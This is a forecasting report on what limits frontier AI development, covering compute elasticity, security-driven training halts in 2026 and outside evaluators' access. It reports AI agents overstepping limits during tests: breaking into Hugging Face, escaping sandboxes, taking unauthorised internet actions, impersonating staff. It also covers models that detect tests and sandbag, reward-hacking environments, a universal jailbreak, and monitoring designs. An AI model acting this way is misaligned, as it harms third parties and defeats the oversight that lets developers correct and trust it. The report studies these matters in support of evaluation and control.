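The data aren't enough to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every company and year. They warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

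The raw-compute estimate is also fragile. It drops to 1.5 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when computing prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which means that even unlimited labour could raise the rate of progress only up to a limit.

How much a shortage of one input slows progress depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows whether they do.

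### Forethought's reply to the compute objection

Before these estimates appeared, Epoch AI had used an elasticity of 0.7 taken from American manufacturing. At that value, even unlimited AI researchers could speed up algorithmic progress only about sixfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, argues that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Manufacturing data typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

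Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Frontier-size experiments are an exception, because the frontier moves as well. But he points out that algorithmic progress didn't slow down even though the world could run fewer of these each year, as training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is the best argument against an elasticity near zero, though it assumes that progress was steady, which is hard to establish when estimates of its rate range from 1.6- to 60-fold a year.

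Davidson's preferred range for σ is roughly 0.83 to 1. In the table, the two ends of that range give similar results with ten times the labour but very different results with 1,000 times. He estimates a 10–40% chance that better software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year.

### When AI does the research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines what could slow research that AI has largely automated. A shortage of human labor could slow it if AI remains bad at some parts of the work, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do hold back all the others. Good data could also run short, although AI might help to produce more.

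If a developer relies on AI systems to do research, a chip shortage reduces both its labour and its experiments, because those systems also run on chips. A developer that relies on human researchers can still hire more people when chips are short. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence on substitution "inconclusive". They instead ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without any growth in other inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research effort by 15% for that to happen. After a gain of about 16 points, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, below the required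 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

The 15% threshold assumes that efficiency triples every year. If it instead rises tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% gain per point. But the fourfold gain applies only to labour. If labour has a weight of one-third and σ = 1, research effort rises 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. So if labour's weight is about right, the conclusion that the process isn't yet self-sustaining holds even with the higher estimate of efficiency growth.

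### Delays from a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing would affect when AI models reach a given time horizon. The time horizon, a measure from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

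In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through computing power spent on experiments. Researchers, human or AI, make no difference. This rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from the start, and it makes the growth of the time horizon proportional to the growth of computing power. With the estimates in the paper,

horizon doublings per year = 0.454 × (training compute doublings + 0.95 × experimental compute doublings).

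The horizon doubles every 6.8 months if both kinds of compute quadruple each year, and every 13.6 months if both only double each year.

The 0.454 comes from comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same training methods. A common slope explained 91% of the variation, although gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. When the team added human researchers to its model, halving the growth of compute slowed the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%.

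For future computing power, they used OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, which imply slower growth from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, half the time | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, half the time | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% of the time | 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. If the levelling off is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

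Since then, time horizons have grown faster than the old trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If horizons were strictly proportional to compute, compute growth would have had to jump from fourfold to more than 25-fold a year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing only fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Even allowing for cheaper chips, something other than total computing power must have contributed.

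*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, attributes the faster pace to developers moving more compute into reinforcement learning. It predicts that the effect will fade in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of spending. Measurements can't yet confirm that, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

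The projected dates therefore look too late, but the main prediction remains untested because the compute slowdown hasn't begun. OpenAI has raised its spending plans since 2025, so the slowdown may start later than the model assumes.

### An experiment that could settle the elasticity

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much the researchers improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well, perhaps using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for people. Some teams would get extra agents, some extra compute for experiments, and some both. The chips that run the agents would need a separate budget.

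A trial to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) would need large changes in inputs. With equal weights, doubling labour raises output 1.33-fold at σ = 0.5, 1.41-fold at σ = 1 and 1.46-fold at σ = 2, and a trial with a few dozen teams could hardly tell these apart. Increasing labour a hundredfold raises output about 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold respectively. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper option, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Doubling is too small a change here too, so the answers would reveal more about the weights than about the elasticity.

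The trial would also have to test whether results from small experiments hold at full scale. Teams could develop methods on models a thousandth the size of frontier models, and the developer could then test them at full scale. Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate is the better guide if the methods that perform best on small models also perform best at full scale, and their frontier estimate is the better guide if the ranking changes. Only a few companies could afford this test.

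### Forecasting without knowing the elasticity

Until someone runs such an experiment, a forecaster should work through several cases instead of choosing one elasticity. Halving the growth rate of compute slows progress by 50% if algorithmic gains depend entirely on compute, and by 28% if efficiency triples every year regardless. Weighting the two cases equally gives an expected slowdown of 39%, but the forecast should report the 50% and 28% figures, since neither case produces a 39% slowdown. A forecaster who expects AI to automate much of the research by 2029 should add a third case, in which faster algorithmic progress cancels out the slowdown.

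If developers with few chips keep discovering methods that larger rivals adopt, compute probably constrains research less than these weights imply. If important methods come almost only from companies with the most compute, or fail when others scale them up, the 50% case deserves more weight.

The elasticity matters much less for the 2029 question of what will limit the size of a training run. Chips could be the limit even if a chip shortage barely slowed the improvement of AI models.

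## Security as a limit on development

A developer may have the chips, power and money for a training run and still hold the run back because it can't yet protect the model from theft or stop it from doing damage during training. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026.

### How protection slows research

Security work takes people away from research and products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, begun in April, that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and took some researchers off training. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer, but a forecast that treated the effort as a one-off would have been wrong within months. By late November, Anthropic had moved dozens more technical staff to safety and security, mostly from its training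 and inference teams, and over 100 others were due to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Isolation restricts the tools that models can use. An agent that learns by writing programs often needs software or web pages from outside. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now runs such programs in stronger sandboxes, which are environments sealed off from its other systems, and separates riskier work from the internet. OpenAI says the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company also barred internet access when it restarted frontier training in October. Without that access, tasks that relied on live websites would need expensive copies of those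 sites.

Safety checks can also reduce the supply of training tasks. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because staff were building environments faster than they could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back only after fixing them.

Finally, security requirements may leave a developer with fewer data centres to choose from. Anthropic has started to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive training and inference. If a developer rents ten equal data centres and only six meet its standard, its largest possible run shrinks by 40%. If it planned to use four sites for customers anyway, it can put less sensitive models in the four that fall short and lose very little. Upgrading a rented site may also depend on the cloud company that owns it.

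### RAND's five security levels

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scale for rating protection against theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each security level (SL) describes the most capable attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | one person, several days, up to $1,000 |
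| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The best of those agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

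Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could reach SL5 at the time. SL5 would require completely isolated networks and special hardware to guard the weights, which they thought might take around five years to develop, probably with help from national security agencies. On that estimate, a developer that began in 2024 would finish around 2029, and one that began in April 2026 around 2031. There seems to be no good public estimate of the total cost, much of which would come from slower work, since researchers on an isolated network can't freely copy files, install software or log in from home.

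AI may shorten this timetable. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But attackers can also use capable models, and they have more reason to steal a model if it is more capable.

No independent body appears to have published a rating of the leading developers on RAND's scale, so their current level has to be inferred. Anthropic's IPO filing names nation-states and insiders as threats, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also delayed its next model, partly to better protect the weights. At OpenAI, agents testing the defences found previously unknown ways out of their sandboxes, which the company says it has fixed. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found other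 weaknesses but had not verified the repairs to those. Neither developer has probably reached SL5, and neither has published enough to support a claim to SL4.

RAND's scale measures protection against theft but not whether a developer can contain its own agents, the issue behind most of the halts in 2026.

### The halts of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. In September, an OpenAI research model obtained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.

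According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI restricted Astra, then an unreleased model, because it suspected that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, and its own safety rules required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later confirmed that the model had this ability.

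The table is based on the developers' own statements, including the one about the September pause quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| Developer and work halted | Start | End | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to reinforcement learning environments | April | about a month later | flawed tasks that rewarded cheating |
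| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | after the July break-in, no date given | after two weeks | stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | no date given | 28 August | stricter safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls | 7 August | in stages, with many jobs still paused on 18 August | Astra's hacking ability |
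| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | after the July disclosures, no date given | several weeks later for most, with some still paused on 31 August | unauthorized access during tests |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September | 1 October | the research model's internet access |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | November | planned for January 2027 | protection of weights, and alignment |

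Alignment here means how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend.

The September pause therefore ended after 11 days. Anthropic's delay continues, and the company says it will extend the delay if its safeguards aren't good enough by January.

Some work continued during each of these halts. During its August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Sam Altman said the pause would affect later releases but not the next one, according to 刘's *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). Anthropic has also continued smaller experiments, which Dario Amodei expects to make up for part of its delay.

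### One-off delays and lasting costs

If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, a two-week halt delays its progress by about two weeks. The delay may be shorter, because new chips keep arriving and other research goes on. A permanent loss of computing power works differently. If a developer loses a share c of its usable computing power for good, and computing power grows by a factor g each year, then

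delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ ln g.

For a 20% loss and fourfold growth, this gives a delay of 0.16 years, or about two months. The developer stays about two months behind its old path but keeps growing as fast as before.

| Usable computing power lost for good | Delay at fourfold growth | Delay at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 10% | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 20% | 2 months | 4 months |
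| 50% | 6 months | 12 months |

OpenAI's new monitoring is a lasting burden of this kind. Automatic detectors check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, so it is less than 20% of the company's total computing power. If this overhead applied to half of OpenAI's work, 100 units of work would need 110 units of computing power, and the delay would be about 25 days. If it applied to everything, the delay would be 48 days. False alarms could add to the delay, because staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes.

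Some security measures slow progress again with each new model. Anthropic is trying out a rule that it won't use a new frontier model to help build more capable ones until 14 days after training ends. This wait delays progress by just over two days if the new model would make researchers 20% more productive, and by a week if it would double their productivity. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after large advances, which would delay progress by 30 to 45 days for each model that would double productivity.

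Restrictions set a developer back most when they lower the growth rate itself. If security reduced growth from 4-fold to 3.5-fold a year, the developer would be almost four months behind after three years, and the gap would keep growing. Frequent halts could have a similar effect. The two OpenAI pauses with a known length add up to 25 days. If a developer lost 25 days in every 90 and couldn't make up any of the work, 4-fold annual growth would fall to 2.7-fold.

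Lost time can also cost far more than investigating an incident. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's research computing is projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026, so leaving all of it idle for two weeks would waste about $730 million. The actual waste was surely much smaller, since OpenAI could give the chips other work.

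### What forecasters expected

Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling limits covered four constraints but not security, so anyone who used it to predict actual training runs needed to account for security separately.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 along with a security forecast, paid much more attention to the subject. In the scenario, the leading developer is at about SL2 in late 2025, and China steals one of its models in early 2027. Security matters mainly because theft helps a rival catch up. In one of the two endings, the developer slows down because of signs of misalignment, but only in late 2027. The scenario's account of 2026 includes nothing like the halts that took place.

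The developers' own policies were a better warning. In 2023, OpenAI published the first version of the framework behind the Astra slowdown, and Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. A forecaster could have used these policies to identify security as a possible limit. Predicting when it would slow development was harder, because that depended on how fast dangerous abilities emerged and whether the companies would keep their word.

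### Whether a chosen pause belongs in a resource forecast

One view is that security does not limit development. A chip shortage limits a developer regardless of its intentions, while a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. Companies can also judge similar risks differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was holding back training, Anthropic said it had no need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. A pause at one company may also change which company leads without changing the size of the largest training run. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its competitors and doesn't achieve its wider safety aims.

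The opposing view is that safeguards are an input like any other. Developers make them from staff time, computing power and equipment, and a company that won't train without them can run short of them. The limit that money sets on training is also partly a choice, since directors decide how much to risk. A forecast of actual training runs that left out pauses would be too high. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

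Security is the binding constraint if a few more security engineers would let a run start sooner. Anthropic's delay to pre-training seems to fit, because the company is waiting for specific improvements. The 14-day wait is a policy, since extra staff would not shorten it, and forecasters should estimate it from the company's intentions and the chance of new laws. Longer pauses are also possible. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at both companies have discussed stopping the training of more advanced models, though neither company had announced a general halt by late November.

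Outsiders may struggle to tell what caused a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic's products kept shipping on schedule. Some Chinese commentators suspected that a "safety pause" could become an excuse for a disappointing training run. Anthropic disclosed its delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so it probably moved the date. But the delay also frees chips to serve customers, and Anthropic was short of chips in the previous quarter, so security can be the true reason for a delay even if the delay hurts the company less than it appears to.

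The 2029 question uses the inclusive definition, which counts chosen pauses under security, so the timing of a pause matters a great deal. At fourfold annual growth, a six-week delay in 2026 would make the largest run at the end of 2029 at most 15% smaller. The same delay in November 2029 could push a finished run past the deadline and decide the answer by itself.

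## How tighter security changes what outsiders can use and test

Security rules that slow a developer down also affect how outsiders can use its models, test them and learn facts about them. Since 2023, some of these kinds of access have narrowed and others have widened.

| Kind of access | 2023–24 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | almost anyone, soon after testing | most models, but developers withhold some models and some abilities |
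| Use by approved customers | mostly the same models as the public | some models and hacking abilities that the public can't use |
| Testing before release | a hundred or more invited testers | government institutes and a few specialist groups |
| Testing without safeguards | invited testers, on unfinished versions | a few evaluators, by agreement |
| Sight of the model's reasoning | everyone, until OpenAI hid it in September 2024 | a few evaluators, and anyone for open-weight models |
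| Weights | anyone for Llama 3.1, nobody outside for GPT-4 | anyone for open-weight models, nobody outside for the leading closed ones |
| Plain facts, such as training compute | published for Llama 3.1, secret for GPT-4 | few technical facts, more financial ones |

Over time, fewer outside testers got access to models, but their access became deeper. In its system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, tested successive versions between March and June 2024. Some versions had few safeguards because OpenAI was still adding them. A year later, specialists had a larger role. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave early versions of its o3 model to outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and to the American and British government institutes.

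In June 2026, METR (2026) tested both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. With this access, METR probably saw more than most of the 2024 testers did. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

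Outside evaluators need to see a model's reasoning more than they used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A model may deliberately underperform when it detects signs of a test, and its chain of thought may reveal this when its answers don't. Evaluators with only the access they had in 2024 would therefore learn less today. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* calls for readable reasoning and standard access for outside evaluators to address this problem.

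### What narrows access and what widens it

Every person who works with a model's weights or code is another possible route for theft. Developers also worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model, by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. At the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4, a billion tokens would cost $15,000, which is unlikely to deter a rival. A model's raw reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows the steps as well as the result, so developers have a commercial reason to hide it, in addition to any safety reason.

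Companies also have a legal reason to be cautious. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a "loss of control". An evaluator's report on such an incident could become evidence in court, so a company's lawyers may want to limit what evaluators see and write.

Law can also widen access, though it has done so only a little. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* says a state expert group recommended outside risk assessments in 2025, citing the tobacco industry's efforts to undermine evidence of harm. California's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require an audit. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a model to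 evaluate it. In the United States, the leading companies agreed to outside auditors in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, widen access without the leading developers' consent. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. To update this estimate, a forecaster can divide the capability gap by how much the closed models improve each year. If open models are 5 points behind on an index where closed models gain 15 points a year, they trail by a third of a year, or four months.

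That calculation probably understates the lag behind what developers have, because it compares released models, and developers may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. The lag may also be longer for particular abilities, such as hacking, than for general benchmarks.

OpenAI warns that once it publishes a model's weights, it can't add protections or withdraw access if attackers remove the safeguards. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* predicts that the Chinese government will reduce its support for open weights for similar reasons. If it does, outsiders could wait much longer for an equivalent of the newest closed models, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

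### Models that the public can't fully use

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Transformer lists it and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber as models that their developers held back for fear of being blamed for a catastrophe. Outside testing continued, and METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon. But researchers whom Anthropic hadn't selected could not directly check the company's claims about the model.

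With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mainly restricted access to one ability, hacking. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking capabilities, while most customers would use a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. A forecast about whether the public can use the best model therefore has to specify the ability as well as the model.

This approach works only if the public version's safeguards hold. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 and needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. Security is a poor reason to skip checking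 the fix, because the check would have revealed little about the model that AISI didn't already know.

A restriction gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. If open-weight models match the restricted ability after nine months, defenders get at most nine months. A shorter lag makes restrictions less useful and increases the pressure on governments to restrict open models too.

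### Accidents during outside tests

Developers can point to real accidents when they argue that broad testing is unsafe. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that one contractor, Irregular, ran the test environments involved in separate disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company invented a business name for an exercise without realising that it matched a real domain. In a small fraction of runs, models considered attacking that domain. The mistake affected a few developers because several relied on the same contractor.

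In July, agents attempting a hacking challenge in AISI's tests took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project.

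AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that block hacking, and it notes that nobody can buy the models in those configurations, so the 8% is no guide to ordinary use. But tests without safeguards reveal the most about a model's abilities, so the most informative access is also the most dangerous. OpenAI says AISI contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it.

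Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations after disclosing its own incidents in July, and later resumed them. Such a halt prevents further accidents, but it removes the outside check just after a company has learned that its models can misbehave. AISI's own response was narrower. It now wants evaluators to justify any internet access, watch tests as they run, and assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions. These precautions cost money, so small evaluators may struggle to meet them.

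Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three more accidents involving the company Trajectory Labs, which happened in October during a third-party alignment evaluation. AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. Developers could cite this as a reason to hold tests in rooms they control. But evaluators become less independent if developers also control the tests' scope and the publication of results.

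### The September pledges on embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-level access". The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm, for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access comparable to an employee's, including conversations with staff and a view of models in training, but says that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded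 evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks stronger. Since October, six METR employees have had office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. This is Anthropic's description, and METR's first critical report will be a better test of it.

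OpenAI announced four partners on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | narrower than the survey METR proposed |
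| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | models' internal workings during training | mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already promised far more.

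Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

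OpenAI's new arrangements for outside researchers improve on its earlier ones. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but could publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

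Apollo Research also has much more time. Its six people working for four months amount to about 500 person-days, while the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI, or at most 18 person-days on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks. Time matters because deep access produces more material than people can read. Redwood Research says OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts of the break-in. According to Mother Jones' critical article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment" than human researchers. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

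Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the tested settings. Even full access would not solve this scientific problem, but observing models in internal use should help, which is a good argument for embedding evaluators.

The accidents are a strong reason to isolate test machines, monitor agents and limit internet access, but they don't explain why evaluators should need approval to interview an employee or publish an unfavourable finding. Trade secrets better explain those limits, though Anthropic has the same kind of secrets and apparently imposes fewer limits on evaluators. OpenAI could therefore probably give evaluators more freedom without making its models easier to steal or more likely to escape.

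### Measurements that forecasters have lost

In 2024, anyone could calculate the training compute of Llama 3.1 from figures Meta published. Developers of the newest closed models generally don't disclose training compute, the number of weights or the size of the training set. Some descriptions of the data are too vague to be useful. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its training data, although OpenAI had listed public, licensed and user-provided information as sources.

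Spending figures only partly replace these facts. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, which at October's price of $2.74 an hour would rent 3.6 billion H100-hours, enough for about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1. If the largest run used between 5% and 50% of this, it took between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This tenfold range equals 20 months of growth at a rate of fourfold a year.

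Estimates of algorithmic progress also become less precise. If effective compute rises 12-fold in a year and outsiders know only that training compute grew between 1.3-fold and 12.6-fold, better methods could have contributed anything from almost nothing to a more than 9-fold gain.

Some measurements fail for reasons other than secrecy. METR had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it chose to analyse the runs. METR's tasks are also too easy for the newest models, and harder tasks would help more than further access.

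Forecasters now know less about what goes into each frontier model, but outsiders can still measure what released models do. In November, Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Forecasters can also still estimate total computing power from chip shipments and satellite images. They know more than before about what frontier AI costs, because Anthropic had to disclose its costs and commitments when it sold shares to the public.

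The lack of figures could also make the 2029 question hard to settle, because a run near the threshold could be impossible to classify if the uncertainty is still tenfold. Forecasters should therefore watch for any law or accord that makes developers report training compute, and whether it requires them to report publicly or only to a regulator.

### Forecasting access two to four years ahead

A useful access forecast covers one kind of user and one kind of access at a time.

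1. State an event that will clearly happen or not by a given date, including the ability as well as the model.
2. Find out who has the access now and on what terms. Evaluators' own statements are better evidence than a developer's pledge, as the different outcomes of the September promises show.
3. Identify who could end the access alone. A company can stop voluntary testing within a day, but repealing an audit law usually takes much longer.
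4. For public use, estimate when the developer will release the ability and when an open-weight model will match it. The earlier date counts, unless a government prevents the release.
5. Estimate the chance of access in each of several scenarios, then average them according to how likely the scenarios are.

For the fourth step, suppose a developer's model gains a new hacking ability in January 2028 and the developer plans to withhold it for 18 months. If open-weight models take nine months to match it, the public gets the ability in October 2028. If governments have stopped the release of such open-weight models by then, the public has to wait until July 2029.

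Three scenarios cover most of the plausible outcomes for the end of 2029. In the first, negotiated access, developers still decide which outsiders get access, and terms differ between companies. Early signs of this scenario would be renewed pilots, more evaluators with the right to publish, and no binding audit law by the end of 2027.

Under licensed access, governments approve the release of the most capable models and require outside audits. Transformer argues that a US executive order in the summer of 2026 already created a de facto licensing system. Other signs of licensed access would be fixed qualifications for auditors, audit funding that doesn't come from the company under review, and penalties for companies that refuse auditors access. Licensing might delay the public's access to new models, but it would let auditors see more of them.

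Closed development would most likely follow a major theft or an attack by escaped agents. Governments would treat frontier models as military secrets, and only officials and cleared contractors could test them. Warning signs include security clearances for ordinary research staff, government institutes that stop publishing results, and controls on open weights in both the United States and China.

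The table uses illustrative probabilities of 50% for negotiated access, 35% for licensed access and 15% for closed development.

| User and access at the end of 2029 | Negotiated | Licensed | Closed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public: strongest model within six months of internal use | 60% | 35% | 5% | 43% |
| Approved security firms: its full hacking ability in that time | 85% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
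| Independent evaluators: tests without safeguards | 80% | 95% | 20% | 76% |
| Independent evaluators: publication without the developer's approval | 35% | 70% | 5% | 43% |
| Academics: weights of a model at most a year behind | 80% | 50% | 30% | 62% |
| Forecasters: published compute of the largest run | 15% | 40% | 5% | 22% |

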